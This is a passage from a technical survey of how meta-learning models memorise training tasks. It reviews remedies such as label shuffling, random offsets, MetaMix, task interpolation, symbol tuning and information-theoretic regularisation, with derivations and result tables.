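On MiniImagenet, MAML gained 15.8 points, 12.5 of them from shuffling labels within the same groups. Prototypical and matching networks gained nothing from that step, as expected, because class order doesn't affect them. They improved only when the groups changed. Shuffling labels within groups therefore mainly helps learners that can memorise labels, while changing the groups also helps learners that can't. Full shuffling prevented both memorisation and learner overfitting in the MAML runs, which had failed in one way or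 the other depending on the random seed.

Rajendran and colleagues collected a small dataset, D'Claw, to check the effect outside the usual benchmarks. A robot hand holds an object between its fingers, and the model must judge from a photograph whether the object is the right way round. Each of the ten objects has a "right" and a "wrong" class, with 35 photographs each, and the tasks are 2-way, so chance is 50%. The gain of 10.6 points is large, but each test used only two objects, and the published figure is an average over three data splits.

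### Why fixed labels did so little harm on Omniglot

With fixed labels, MAML reached 98.1% accuracy on Omniglot in Rajendran and colleagues' 5-way tasks but only 7.8% in Yin and colleagues' 20-way tasks. Yin and colleagues gave each character a permanent label but kept drawing new combinations of characters, while Rajendran and colleagues also kept the combinations fixed.

Early stopping may have helped Rajendran and colleagues. They tested the model every 1,000 steps on 100 characters kept out of training, and used the version that did best. A run that learned to adapt and later began to memorise would still have produced a good score.

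A later experiment identifies what is probably the most important difference. In *The Role of Deconfounding in Meta-learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained MAML on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, using a shallow network and a deeper one.

| Network | Training tasks, before any gradient step | New tasks, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 14.4% | 87.4% |
| Deep | 98.6% | 8.8% |

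The deep network memorised the labels and came close to Yin and colleagues' result. The shallow network memorised few of them and learned to adapt, even with 20 classes. Jiang and colleagues describe Rajendran's network as one of the deeper ones, but Rajendran and colleagues write that they used the network from the original MAML code, whose design Jiang's shallow network also follows. So depth probably explains most of the gap between 7.8% and 98.1%, with the smaller number of classes and early stopping explaining some of the rest.

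A larger network may therefore take the shortcut on the same tasks where a small one gets good results. Shuffling the labels removes that risk, since a larger network is no better than a small one at predicting random labels without the task data.

### Adding the same offset to every angle

Angles have no class numbers to shuffle, so for the pose tasks Rajendran and colleagues add a random number to every angle in a task:

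y′ = y + ε

Angles that pass the end of the ten-unit scale start again from 0. This key suits the pose tasks because adding a constant to all of an object's angles has the same effect as giving the object a new reference pose. If the sofa's reference pose changes each time the sofa appears, a network can no longer use a stored pose and has to infer the current one from D, as it would for an unfamiliar object.

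In MAML, adding offsets reduced the mean squared error on new objects from 5.39 to 4.99 with the original weight decay, and from 3.74 to 2.34 (a typical error of about 1.5 units) without it. The much larger gain without weight decay suggests that weight decay was preventing the network from learning the changed tasks properly. Offsets also improved the CNP.

The choice of offsets matters. Rajendran and colleagues let the CNP's offset take any value in a range, but the same method made MAML *underfit*, so it did worse even on the training tasks. The gap between training and test error shrank, which means the offsets had reduced overfitting, but both errors were too high. The researchers suspect that so much random variation made the gradients too noisy for their network, batch size and learning rates. They didn't test whether a larger network would solve the problem.

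Limiting the offset to 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 solved the problem. These appear to be fractions of a full turn, since Rajendran and colleagues note that using many such values approaches an offset drawn from the whole circle. If so, the model must distinguish four reference poses, which adds log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Plain MAML did best with two values, or 1 bit, and MAML with a version of Yin and colleagues' penalty did best with four. Using more values than that increased the error for both.

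The amount of added uncertainty therefore has to be tuned. The theorem gives the number of bits the model must recover from the support set, but not how many it can learn to recover in the available training. Rajendran and colleagues held out a tenth of the training data to choose the amount of noise, then returned that data to the training set before the final runs.

They also tried offsets on their simpler problem, in which each sine wave had its own short interval. They moved each wave up or down by a random amount of up to one unit, so a single curve could no longer fit them all. MAML then adapted to test waves faster and more accurately. Even plain MAML learned the test waves to some extent after a few gradient steps, because the problem is so easy.

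### Blending examples and tasks

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation*, object that a constant offset is too easy to learn. A network can add a constant to all its answers by changing its output bias, a single number added at the last layer. MAML could use D to correct that number and learn little else that helps on new tasks. The objection is reasonable for offsets in general but weaker for the pose tasks, where finding an unknown offset is a large part of what a new object requires.

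Their alternative, MetaMix, changes the examples that MAML uses in its outer step. In place of the ordinary queries, it uses blends of queries and support examples from the same task:

x_mix = λx_s + (1 − λ)x_q
y_mix = λy_s + (1 − λ)y_q

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each pair. If λ = 0.3 and the support and query pictures show angles of 2 and 8, the target for the blended picture is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2. The method can also blend the network's internal representations of the two pictures. For classification, Yao and colleagues add a second change, *channel shuffle*, which replaces part of one class's representation with the corresponding part of another's, in the same way for support examples and queries.

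The MetaMix paper proves that the method makes the model's answers depend more on the support set. The guaranteed increase equals the uncertainty in the model's answers to the support examples given the starting weights. The paper argues that this is hardly ever zero, because the starting weights are unlikely to fit those examples. But in a model that has memorised its tasks completely, the starting weights do fit them, so the guarantee is weakest when it is most needed. For example, a network that already knows an object's reference pose could, in principle, work out the target for a blend of two pictures of that object without using the support set.

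MetaMix still improved results in their experiments. One used 4,276 drug-research tasks, in which the model predicts how strongly chemical compounds act on a particular protein. The score is R², the squared correlation between predicted and measured activity. On the first of four groups of test proteins, MetaMix raised the average R² of a stabilised MAML variant from 0.367 to 0.413. Mixing queries only with other queries, which is closer to ordinary augmentation, raised it to 0.388, so nearly half of the gain on that group didn't depend on mixing in the support set.

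*Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation* (Yao, Zhang and Finn, 2021) introduces MLTI, a method for designers who have only a few training tasks. Unlike MetaMix, it blends data from different tasks. For pose prediction, MLTI takes two objects and blends their pictures and their angles in the same proportion. It does this for both the support set and the queries, producing a complete new task about an object somewhere between, say, a sofa and an aeroplane. In classification, averaging the labels would make no sense because class 1 may mean "dog" in one task and "piano" in another, so MLTI blends the pictures of one class from each task and treats the result as a new class.

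Fifty objects make 1,225 different pairs, each of which the program can blend in any proportion, so MLTI fills in the gaps between training tasks without new data. The resulting tasks don't necessarily contradict each other, however, so a network that could recognise both objects in a blend, recall their reference poses and judge the proportion could still answer without D. Blending makes this much harder, but only an unpredictable change of labels makes it impossible. Yao and colleagues report that MLTI did better than six earlier remedies across eight datasets, including pose prediction and medical images. They also prove that, for simplified networks, it penalises complexity more strongly than blending within tasks does.

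### A causal explanation

Jiang and colleagues offer a different explanation of why changing the labels helps, based on a *confounder*, a common cause that makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. In MAML, each outer step starts from the weights left by the previous step. If the labels have the same meaning in every step, they influence both the old weights and the new ones, so the two sets of weights are linked through the labels as well as through what the model learned by adapting to the support sets. They identify this link through the labels as the cause of memorisation.

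On this account, changing the labels helps because the labels in one step no longer predict those in the next. Jiang and colleagues argue that random offsets and MetaMix break this link only partly, because the changed labels in different steps aren't completely independent. Penalties on the weights, the other main kind of remedy, weaken the link but also make it harder for the model to adapt.

They propose two methods of their own, neither of which changes the original labels. Both are based on *front-door adjustment*, a technique from causal statistics, which here involves averaging over different versions of the old weights. One method switches off a random part of the network whenever the network answers a training query. The other also trains the network to predict which of several groups, or bins, an example belongs to.

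The following table compares these methods on new tasks. Pose scores are mean squared errors, so lower is better. The classification tasks use fixed labels and the shallow network.

| Method with MAML | Pose, 10 examples | Pose, 15 examples | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 3.10 | 2.41 | 87.4% | 32.9% |
| Random offsets | 2.55 | 2.15 | not tested | not tested |
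| MetaMix (with channel shuffle for classification) | 2.44 | 2.00 | 92.1% | 39.3% |
| Both methods of Jiang and colleagues | 2.40 | 1.93 | 92.9% | 39.9% |

All three remedies appear to help, but the table doesn't establish which is best, because their 95% confidence intervals on the pose tasks overlap, with margins of about 0.13 to 0.27. Jiang and colleagues' clearest result is on the deep Omniglot network, where their methods raised accuracy on new characters from 8.8% to 84.4%. Accuracy before the first gradient step fell from 98.6% to 5.1%, which is almost exactly chance, so the network had stopped memorising the labels.

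This shows that the methods work, but it only weakly supports the causal explanation. Switching off random parts of a network also makes it harder for the network to memorise exact labels, so it might help for that simpler reason.

Jiang and colleagues also report results with ordinary shuffled labels, which are more useful for choosing a remedy. On 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet, plain MAML reached 48.7% with shuffled labels, compared with 39.9% when the labels were fixed and both of their methods were used. Adding the methods to shuffled labels raised accuracy only to 50.1%, a gain smaller than the baseline's margin of error of nearly two points. Shuffling the labels is therefore the better first step when it is possible.

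### Symbol tuning in language models

Prompts for language models often reveal the task through both an instruction, such as to judge whether a review is favourable, and the labels on the examples, such as "positive" and "negative". The model can then answer without learning anything from the examples. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) remove both clues by fine-tuning models on prompts that have no instruction and use arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", in place of the usual labels. They describe the method as a form of label augmentation, similar to that of Rajendran and colleagues but applied to large language models.

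The training prompts came from 22 public classification datasets, with two to ten examples of each class. The program chose labels from about 30,000 integers, words and combinations of letters. If each symbol is equally likely, there are log₂ 30,000, or about 15, bits of uncertainty about the correct label, but the model can easily recover most of them by seeing which symbols appear in the prompt. In a task with two classes, it then has to work out only which symbol belongs to which class, which is one bit. A model that copied symbols from the prompt without learning this would be right half the time.

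Wei and colleagues tested Google's Flan-PaLM models on 11 datasets not used in symbol tuning or the earlier instruction tuning, with four examples per class and new symbols. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Guessing would score 42.4%.

| What the prompt contains besides the examples' inputs | 8 billion weights | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and usual labels | 63.9% → 57.6% | 74.3% → 75.5% | 82.2% → 84.4% |
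| Usual labels, no instructions | 61.6% → 54.3% | 70.0% → 70.8% | 77.4% → 78.8% |
| Instructions, arbitrary labels | 42.4% → 58.2% | 57.0% → 71.4% | 70.7% → 80.0% |
| Arbitrary labels, no instructions | 44.2% → 52.8% | 50.5% → 60.3% | 58.1% → 63.6% |

The models improved most when the prompt gave instructions but used arbitrary labels. The instructions specified what to judge, so the models only had to learn which symbol stood for which answer. Gains were smaller when the models had to infer the rule from the examples, and even the largest model reached only 63.6%. Symbol tuning therefore seems to help more with matching symbols to familiar categories than with learning unfamiliar ones.

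The models also improved on tasks unlike any in the tuning data. On problems where the model has to find a rule that transforms lists of numbers, such as removing the last number, accuracy rose by 18.2 percentage points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. The tuning data contained only language classification tasks, so the models can't have memorised these rules from it.

Reversed labels were a harder test. Tuning raised accuracy, measured against the reversed labels, by 26.5 to 34.0 points, but accuracy had started far below chance and on average was still not significantly above it after tuning. The models did follow the reversal on some datasets.

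Symbol tuning made the small 8-billion-weight model score 6.3 points lower on prompts with instructions and usual labels. Wei and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the symbols and lost some of its prior knowledge. Tuning on only one or two datasets also lowered accuracy on prompts with the usual labels, but raised it on prompts with arbitrary ones. Most of the benefit came within the first 1,000 to 2,000 training steps. Mixing in as little as 16% symbol-tuning data changed the results in the table considerably, but models learned to follow reversed labels only with a much larger share.

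These models are several generations old by 2026, so the figures don't show how much a current model would gain. Reversed labels remained difficult for some later models, including the small open ones that Krishna Kumar tested in 2025, but this would count against symbol tuning only if those models' developers had used it. In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues applied the same principle to questions about pictures by adding blank and mismatched images to their training data. The same question then requires an answer with one image and a refusal with another, so the text alone no longer determines the right response.

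### When the labels carry meaning

Relabelling works when part of the label is arbitrary, such as which class number dogs get or which pose of a sofa counts as zero. Yin and colleagues gave pose prediction as an example of a problem where labels can't be shuffled, but the offsets show that a designer can sometimes find another arbitrary part to change.

Their medical example is more difficult. Symptoms and prescriptions are closely related, so assigning drugs to symptoms at random would destroy the knowledge the model needs. Suppose the designer keeps the treatments the same but gives every drug a random code for each patient. If the record shows that code 7 brought down a fever, the model can infer that code 7 is a fever drug. But the record of a patient who has never taken an antibiotic gives almost no clue to the antibiotic's code, so the model couldn't prescribe one.

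In terms of the theorem, the random codes would raise H(Y′|X), but D couldn't remove all of the added uncertainty, so the model would be learning to guess. Before adding a key, a designer should check that the support set is enough to recover it, and that a real new task could differ from the training tasks in the same way. Random reference poses pass the second check because a new sofa can have any reference pose, but random drug assignments fail it because no new patient will need a randomly chosen drug.

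Sometimes the designer can instead remove the information that identifies the task from the query. In Yin and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, leaving out the amplitude code was enough. Deleting a patient's name or a machine's serial number may also work, provided that the remaining inputs don't identify the task. But a model can't judge an object's angle from a picture without seeing its shape, or prescribe sensibly without the symptoms that make a patient recognisable.

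## Limiting what the model can store or read from the query

When the labels carry meaning and the query has to include whatever identifies the task, a designer can change the training objective instead of the data. Yin and colleagues do this with *meta-regularisation*, a penalty that discourages memorising without discouraging adaptation.

A model can draw its answer from the query x*, the weights θ and the task data D. Yin and colleagues limit how much information it can get from the query and the weights, so that it has to get the rest from D to be accurate. Rewarding a high I(ŷ*;D|x*,θ) would be more direct, but computing that quantity means averaging the model's answers over every support set it might have received.

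### A noisy copy of the query

One version of the penalty limits how much information the model gets from the query x*. An encoder uses x* to compute the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution q(z*|x*,θ), then samples a noisy vector z* from it. The rest of the network receives only z* and D.

The penalty on z* is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. KL(q‖r) is the average of ln(q/r) over draws from q, and it measures how far q is from a reference distribution r. Here r is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the query. A coordinate of z* with mean μ and variance σ² then costs

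½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

in *nats*, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 costs nothing, and it is also useless, since it contains the same noise for every picture. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 costs about 3.8 nats.

To see why this penalty makes the model use D, start from the fact that x* has no further influence on the answer once z* and D are known. With θ fixed throughout, the chain rule for mutual information gives

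I(ŷ*;D|z*) = I(ŷ*;x*|z*) + I(ŷ*;D|x*,z*) ≥ I(ŷ*;x*|z*)

So if the answer is related to the query in a way that z* doesn't account for, the connection must run through D, which comes from the same task as the query. The chain rule also gives

I(ŷ*;x*|z*) = I(x*;ŷ*) − I(x*;z*) + I(x*;z*|ŷ*) ≥ I(x*;ŷ*) − I(x*;z*)

Finally, I(x*;z*) is at most the average KL cost, because measuring z* against r instead of its true overall distribution can only raise the figure. Together these steps give

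I(ŷ*;D|z*,θ) ≥ I(x*;ŷ*|θ) − E[KL(q(z*|x*,θ)‖r(z*))]

where E is the average over queries. The model must therefore rely on D if its answers track the query closely while z* stays cheap. Yin and colleagues leave the first part to the ordinary training loss, since answers unrelated to both x* and D would be inaccurate. The new objective is the query loss plus β times the KL cost, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

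This inequality concerns what D adds to z*, not to x*. On the training tasks, a clear picture already determines the right angle, so D can't add anything to it, but D can add a lot to a blurred copy.

On the sine waves with the smaller support set, this version cut MAML's error on new tasks from 0.46 to 0.17 and the CNP's from 0.91 to 0.10.

### When the answer passes through the bottleneck

On the pose tasks with this version of the penalty, some runs adapted and others memorised, depending on the learning rate. Runs with lower training loss had higher error on new objects.

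Yin and colleagues hypothesise that the encoder may solve the whole problem before the noise is added, which fits the results. It could work out the angle from a memorised reference pose and put only that angle into z*. Rounded to 32 sectors, the angle takes 5 bits, or about 3.5 nats. A model that adapts has to pass on the object's apparent angle in the picture, which takes at least as much information at the same precision, so the penalty doesn't favour adaptation. The inequality still holds, but once z* contains the answer, I(x*;z*) is at least as large as I(x*;ŷ*), so the right side can't be above zero.

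### Making stored knowledge expensive

The other version penalises information stored in the weights. An encoder that outputs finished angles has to store fifty reference poses, so the penalty is large even if each answer is short.

The derivation starts from the training loss. Let ξ be the unknown parameters of the process that generates the tasks. Yin and colleagues split the expected loss into several terms, using a method that Achille and Soatto developed for single tasks. Only one term has a minus sign:

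−I(y*,D;θ|x*,ξ)

This is the information that the weights hold about the particular training tasks, beyond what follows from ξ. Training can lower the loss by making this information larger, which amounts to memorising. The penalty counteracts this by using an upper bound on the same quantity:

I(y*,D;θ|x*,ξ) ≤ E[KL(q(θ|M)‖r(θ))]

Here M is the full set of training tasks, q(θ|M) gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with a learned mean and variance, and r(θ) is again the standard Gaussian.

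The bound is loose. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) points out that the KL term also limits the information the weights hold about the inputs and labels together. The penalty therefore also discourages the encoder from learning what images look like, which a model that adapts needs to learn too. The paper also notes that if the two Gaussians have equal, fixed variances, the KL term reduces to a squared distance between weights. With r centred on zero, this is ordinary weight decay. Unlike weight decay, meta-regularisation learns how much noise each weight can tolerate and exempts part of the network.

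### Which weights pay

For MAML, the penalty applies to the weights θ of the early layers, which turn the picture into an intermediate representation. These weights don't change in the inner step. The later layers have weights θ̃, which adapt to D and carry no penalty.

1. Draw the early weights θ from their Gaussians.
2. Pass the support pictures and the queries through the early layers to get z and z*.
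3. Take gradient steps on D, changing only the later weights: φ = θ̃ − α∇L_D(θ̃).
4. Compute the query loss from z* and the adapted weights φ.
5. Change θ̃ to reduce the query loss, and change the means and variances of θ to reduce the query loss plus β·KL.

For a new task, the method draws several sets of early weights, adapts to D separately with each, and averages the predictions. In the CNP, the penalty applies to the image encoder but not to the layers that summarise D and produce the answer.

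The free layers could also store reference poses, but they receive the query only through the noisy early layers. Looking up a pose requires a reliable signal of which object is present, and the early layers can provide one only if their weights become more precise, which raises the KL penalty. In the sine-wave experiment, the weights attached to the amplitude code shrank almost to zero, so the later layers barely received the code.

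The toy model with a task code shows the trade-off. Let ŷ = vx + ωcx, where the inner step adapts v, and ω reads the code c and pays the penalty. The training tasks are y = 3x with c = +1 and y = −3x with c = −1. With a fixed variance of 1, ω costs ω²/2. Starting from v = 0, one inner step of size 0.25 removes half the error, so for the query x* = 1, and ignoring the noise in ω, the objective is

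(3 − ω)²/4 + βω²/2

which is smallest at ω = 3/(1 + 2β). Without a penalty, ω is 3 and the model has memorised both tasks. With β = 1 it falls to 1, and as β grows it approaches zero. With an inner step of 0.5, though, the model would reach the right answer from any starting point, so even a tiny penalty would remove ω altogether. The penalty needed therefore depends on how well the model can adapt.

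### What the PAC-Bayes bound guarantees

Yin and colleagues also support the penalty on weights with a *PAC-Bayes bound*, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a randomised model can do on new data than on its training data. Suppose there are n training tasks with m queries each, the error lies between 0 and 1, and P is a distribution over the weights chosen before training. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

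error on new tasks ≤ average training error + C·√(KL(q(θ)‖P) + ln(n(m + 1)/δ))

C = √(1/(2(m − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1)))

The distance training has moved the weights from P thus limits the gap between training tasks and new tasks. The two parts of C correspond to the finite number of queries per task and the finite number of tasks. The proof applies a standard bound to each and combines the two bounds.

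The pose experiment had n = 50 and m = 15. With δ = 0.05,

C = √(1/28) + √(1/98) ≈ 0.29
ln(50 × 16/0.05) = ln 16,000 ≈ 9.68

If the KL term is 1,000 nats, a modest amount for a network with thousands of weights, the added term is 0.29 × √1,009.68, or about 9.2. The bound is then uninformative because the error can't exceed 1. Even with a KL of zero, the added term is 0.90, and it passes 1 once the KL exceeds about 2.2 nats.

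To get a penalty proportional to KL, Yin and colleagues replace the square root with a straight line that approximates it near KL = 0. This gives

β = C/(2√ln(n(m + 1)/δ)) ≈ 0.29/(2 × 3.11) ≈ 0.047

The straight line is a poor approximation at 1,000 nats, where the true slope is only about 0.0046. In practice, Yin and colleagues chose β by testing values on validation tasks. The theorem also assumes that the rule for adapting is fixed in advance, but training also adjusts the free weights θ̃, which the KL term doesn't include. The bound gives a reason to penalise information in the weights, but it doesn't predict how well the penalised model will perform.

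### Results with the penalty

The experiments are better evidence. The table compares plain models with models that have the penalty on weights. It reports mean squared error for waves and poses, and accuracy with fixed labels for the classification tasks.

| New tasks | MAML | MAML with penalty | CNP | CNP with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine waves, smaller support set | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
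| Sine waves, larger support set | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Object pose | 5.39 | 2.26 | 8.48 | 2.89 |
| Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | 7.8% | 83.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | 50.7% | 94.1% | not tested | not tested |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 1-shot | 26.3% | 43.6% | not tested | not tested |
| MiniImagenet, 5-way 5-shot | 41.6% | 53.8% | not tested | not tested |

Pre-update accuracy confirms that the penalty stopped the memorising. On the 1-shot tasks it fell to chance, from 99.2% to 5.0% on Omniglot and from 99.4% to 20.0% on MiniImagenet. TAML, an earlier variant of MAML, tries to prevent memorising by pushing the starting weights towards giving every class equal probability. Its 1-shot accuracy was only 9.6% on new Omniglot characters and 26.1% on new MiniImagenet classes, and its pre-update accuracy on MiniImagenet was still 99.4%.

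On the pose tasks, the penalty also reduced MAML's standard deviation across runs from 1.31 to 0.09. With the penalty, every learning rate that Yin and colleagues tried led to adaptation, and runs with a lower training loss had a lower error on new objects. This helps in practice because an engineer can't safely choose between unpenalised runs by their training loss.

Standard penalties did much less for the CNP. Weight decay reduced its pose error only to 6.86. *Bayes-by-Backprop*, applied to all the weights, reduced it to 7.73. Like meta-regularisation, this method gives each weight a Gaussian distribution and penalises its KL divergence. Because the two methods are so similar, meta-regularisation's lower error of 2.89 probably comes mostly from exempting the layers that process D.

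Yin and colleagues varied the penalty strength β on the pose tasks and found large errors at both ends of the range. The model still memorised when β was small, and its weights held too little information to do the task when β was large. Tuning β requires validation tasks, which may be scarce when there are few tasks overall. On Omniglot with the usual shuffled labels, a small β slightly improved MAML, so the penalty needn't do harm where memorising is already impossible.

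Two comparisons make the classification results less impressive. On MiniImagenet, the penalised model beat the nearest-neighbour rule by less than three percentage points with either one or five examples per class. On Omniglot, Jiang and colleagues' shallow network reached 87.4% without any remedy, so a smaller network might have worked as well as the penalty.

Yin and colleagues also didn't test the penalty on the kind of problem that motivates it. A designer could fix their test problems without it, by deleting the amplitude code from the sine waves, adding offsets to the poses and shuffling the class labels. The penalty matters most for problems like the medical one, where none of these remedies is available.

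### Removing the penalty in a re-run

Rajendran and colleagues object to "crippling the model by limiting its access" to the query. They argue that it is hard to predict how limiting a model's capacity will affect its performance on new tasks, and prefer to change the labels. They re-ran the pose experiments with Yin and colleagues' code, with and without random offsets. Removing the weight decay cut plain MAML's error from 5.39 to 3.74, which closed just over half of the original gap between plain MAML and the penalised version.

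| Mean squared error on new objects | Original labels | Random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, with weight decay | 5.39 | 4.99 |
| MAML, without weight decay | 3.74 | 2.34 |
| MAML, random weights, β = 0.001 | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| MAML, random weights, β = 0 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.51 |
| CNP, with penalty | 2.89 | 2.51 |

The fourth row, the most informative, keeps the randomly drawn weights but sets the penalty to zero. With the original labels, this reduces the error from 3.74 to 2.80, and adding the penalty brings it to 2.41. These two averages aren't clearly different, since each comes from five runs and the unpenalised runs had a standard deviation of 0.73. But the penalised runs had a standard deviation of only 0.04, so the penalty's main benefit to MAML here may be preventing bad runs.

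With offsets, the KL penalty no longer helps. The lowest error, 1.61, came with β at zero, and the CNP's error was 2.51 with or without the penalty. Rajendran and colleagues describe offsets and regularisation as complementary. Their results support this for the random weights, which reduced MAML's error from 2.34 to 1.61 when combined with offsets, but not for the KL penalty. Offsets already stop the network from relying on stored poses, so a penalty on storing them adds little.

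Rajendran and colleagues also had trouble reproducing Yin and colleagues' 2.26 for penalised MAML, even with the public code and settings that the original team suggested by email. They suspect that another setting, such as a learning rate, differed. But their 2.41 is close enough to support the original finding. The penalty is still worth trying for a designer who can't change the labels, particularly with a CNP, whose pose error it cut by about two thirds.

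### Pushing the adapted weights apart

Pan and colleagues take the opposite approach and reward the model when different support sets have different effects. Their *mutual-exclusiveness regulariser* pushes MAML's adapted weights for different tasks apart by adding a term to the query loss for randomly chosen pairs of tasks i and j:

λ[η − d(φᵢ, φⱼ)/d(eᵢ, eⱼ)]

Here d is the straight-line distance, φᵢ are the adapted weights, eᵢ is an encoding of the task data, λ is the strength, and η is meant as a target for the ratio. Dividing by the distance between encodings lets similar tasks keep similar weights.

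On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, the regulariser raised MAML's accuracy on new characters from 22.5% to 58.4% at the best of six settings. The other five gave between 24.2% and 41.9%. The standard deviations were mostly between 14 and 25 percentage points, so some of the difference between settings may be chance. η is a constant in the formula, so changing it can't affect the gradient, yet accuracy fell from 58.4% to 37.3% when η rose from 1 to 3 with λ unchanged. Either the code used a different formula, or random variation between runs accounts for the whole drop.

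Pan and colleagues also tested the idea on their memory-augmented network, where the regulariser acts on the summaries of the task data. The version that worked best uses an absolute value to keep the ratio near its target. It raised accuracy on 5-way tasks from 23% to 59%, above the 45% the network reached with shuffled labels. On 10-way tasks it raised accuracy from 11% to 26%, below the 32% with shuffled labels, and the two simpler versions stayed close to chance. Error was also lower in a preliminary test on pose prediction.

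However, a large distance doesn't show that the model has learned anything useful from D. Identifying the task would also put the summaries far apart, so a network could satisfy the regulariser that way and still fail on new tasks.

### Pruning and noisy gradients

More recent methods interfere with the starting weights during training. In *Improving Generalization in Meta-Learning via Meta-Gradient Augmentation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) temporarily remove some weights before the inner step, so the network has to adapt again with those that remain. They then add the gradients from these reduced networks to the usual outer step. They either remove weights at random or score each weight by how much the query loss changes without it, and remove those that appear to hold the most memorised information. They report improvements for several kinds of learner. But the score can't distinguish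 weights that store a pose from weights that every task needs, such as those that detect edges, because removing either would raise the loss.

Gogoi and colleagues leave the network intact and add random noise to its gradient steps, hoping to steer training away from the memorisation solution. On 20-way 1-shot Omniglot with fixed labels, they report 82.4% accuracy, up from 7.8% for plain MAML and close to the 83.3% for Yin and colleagues' penalty. On 5-way 1-shot MiniImagenet, their best result with noise is 32.6%, well below the penalty's 43.6%.

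The noise probably isn't responsible for the Omniglot gain. Its standard deviation there was only around 10⁻⁷, and accuracy was 82.36% whether Gogoi and colleagues added it to the inner step, the outer step or both. Their plain MAML figures match Yin and colleagues' exactly, so they seem to have copied those figures instead of running plain MAML on their own network, which follows the original MAML design. Jiang and colleagues' shallow network also follows that design, and without any remedy it scored 87.4% on Omniglot and 32.9% on MiniImagenet, slightly better than the noisy version on both.

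## Choosing the number and variety of tasks and the length of training

A designer can also collect more tasks without changing the labels or the training objective. In the description-length example, memorising lost its advantage once there were enough tasks. The number needed depends on the network, how much the tasks differ and how long training lasts. Most of the evidence comes from small transformers and artificial tasks, which researchers can produce in any number.

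### Turning one set of digits into thousands of tasks

No collection of real datasets contains thousands of comparable tasks, so Kirsch and colleagues made their tasks from scrambled and relabelled MNIST digits. Every image in a task is multiplied by the same random matrix, so labelled examples still show which patterns go with which label. They fixed the pool of tasks before training and drew every training sequence from it.

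In principle, the task here can be identified from the query alone, because each matrix leaves its own traces in the images. A network given only the query could therefore memorise these tasks, up to a number proportional to its size. Kirsch and colleagues connect this limit with an earlier finding that networks store a roughly constant number of bits per weight.

A transformer that also receives labelled examples can avoid this limit. As the pool of training tasks grew, the transformers went from memorising to identifying tasks, and then to using a general procedure for learning from examples. The last change required at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network. After it, there seemed to be no limit to the number of tasks a transformer could handle.

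The change to a general procedure is abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller transformer with 32 random seeds at each of several task pool sizes. The final training losses fell into two clusters, one for runs that had memorised or identified tasks and one for runs that generalised, with almost nothing between them. Some runs began to generalise at about 6,000 tasks, and all of them did with larger pools. A single run near that boundary could therefore give either result, depending on the seed.

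In these runs the generalising solution had a lower training loss than the memorising one, the reverse of the pose experiments. A network can easily memorise fifty reference poses, but it memorises thousands of digit tasks less accurately as the pool grows, until learning from the examples gives a lower loss. Choosing the run with the lowest training loss therefore works when there are too many tasks to memorise, but selects a memorising run when there are few. An engineer usually doesn't know beforehand which case applies.

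The network also needs enough memory to store what it learns from the examples. Kirsch and colleagues compared several designs and found that the size of the *state*, the information a network carries forward from the examples to the query, predicted success on new tasks better than the number of weights did. A transformer keeps a record of every example, so its state grows with the prompt. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, has a state of fixed size. After 99 examples of a new MNIST task, an LSTM classified 25.4% of images correctly, compared with 73.7% for the transformer. Adding training tasks may therefore do little for a model whose state is too small to hold the task data.

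### When more tasks stall the training

A larger pool of tasks also makes training harder to start. With 65,536 tasks made from clothing pictures, the training loss barely moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. During this plateau, the transformer learned small regularities in the training tasks, and its loss on new tasks rose. Someone who tracked only the loss on new tasks might have stopped the run shortly before the model learned to use its examples.

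Larger pools lengthened the plateau, and larger batches shortened it. When training ended at 50,000 steps, each run had memorised, generalised or remained stuck on the plateau. The runs that generalised had a large enough batch and a pool that was large but not too large. The upper limit on pool size partly reflects when training stopped, since Kirsch and colleagues note that a stuck run might have left the plateau with more steps.

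Despite the advice to shuffle labels, one of their remedies kept the digit classes in one fixed order for part of every batch and shuffled only the rest. This removed the plateau. The network first memorised the fixed order and then learned from the examples, even when most of the batch used that order. For one of their main experiments, they drew from about 33.5 million tasks and used the fixed order 90% of the time. The fixed order probably did no lasting harm because each task still scrambled the images with its own random matrix, so knowing that sevens carry the label 7 doesn't help a network that can't yet tell which images are sevens.

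### Two ways to answer a regression prompt

In-context linear regression allows a more exact comparison, because researchers can calculate what an ideal memorising model would answer. Each task is a list of numbers w, and each example follows y = w·x plus random noise with variance σ². The designer draws the queries independently of w, so a query alone contains no information about its task.

An ideal learner considers every task that might be present, weights each by how well it fits the examples, and takes the average. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, by Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), derives this estimate, which for a finite list of tasks is

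ŵ = Σ p(w)F(w)w / Σ p(w)F(w)

F(w) = exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

Here p(w) is the probability of each task before any examples arrive, and F(w) is the fit. The learner then answers ŵ·x*. Wurgaft and colleagues compare transformers with two versions of this learner that differ only in p(w).

The *memorising predictor* gives equal probability to the n training tasks and none to any other:

ŵ_mem = Σᵢ F(wᵢ)wᵢ / Σᵢ F(wᵢ)

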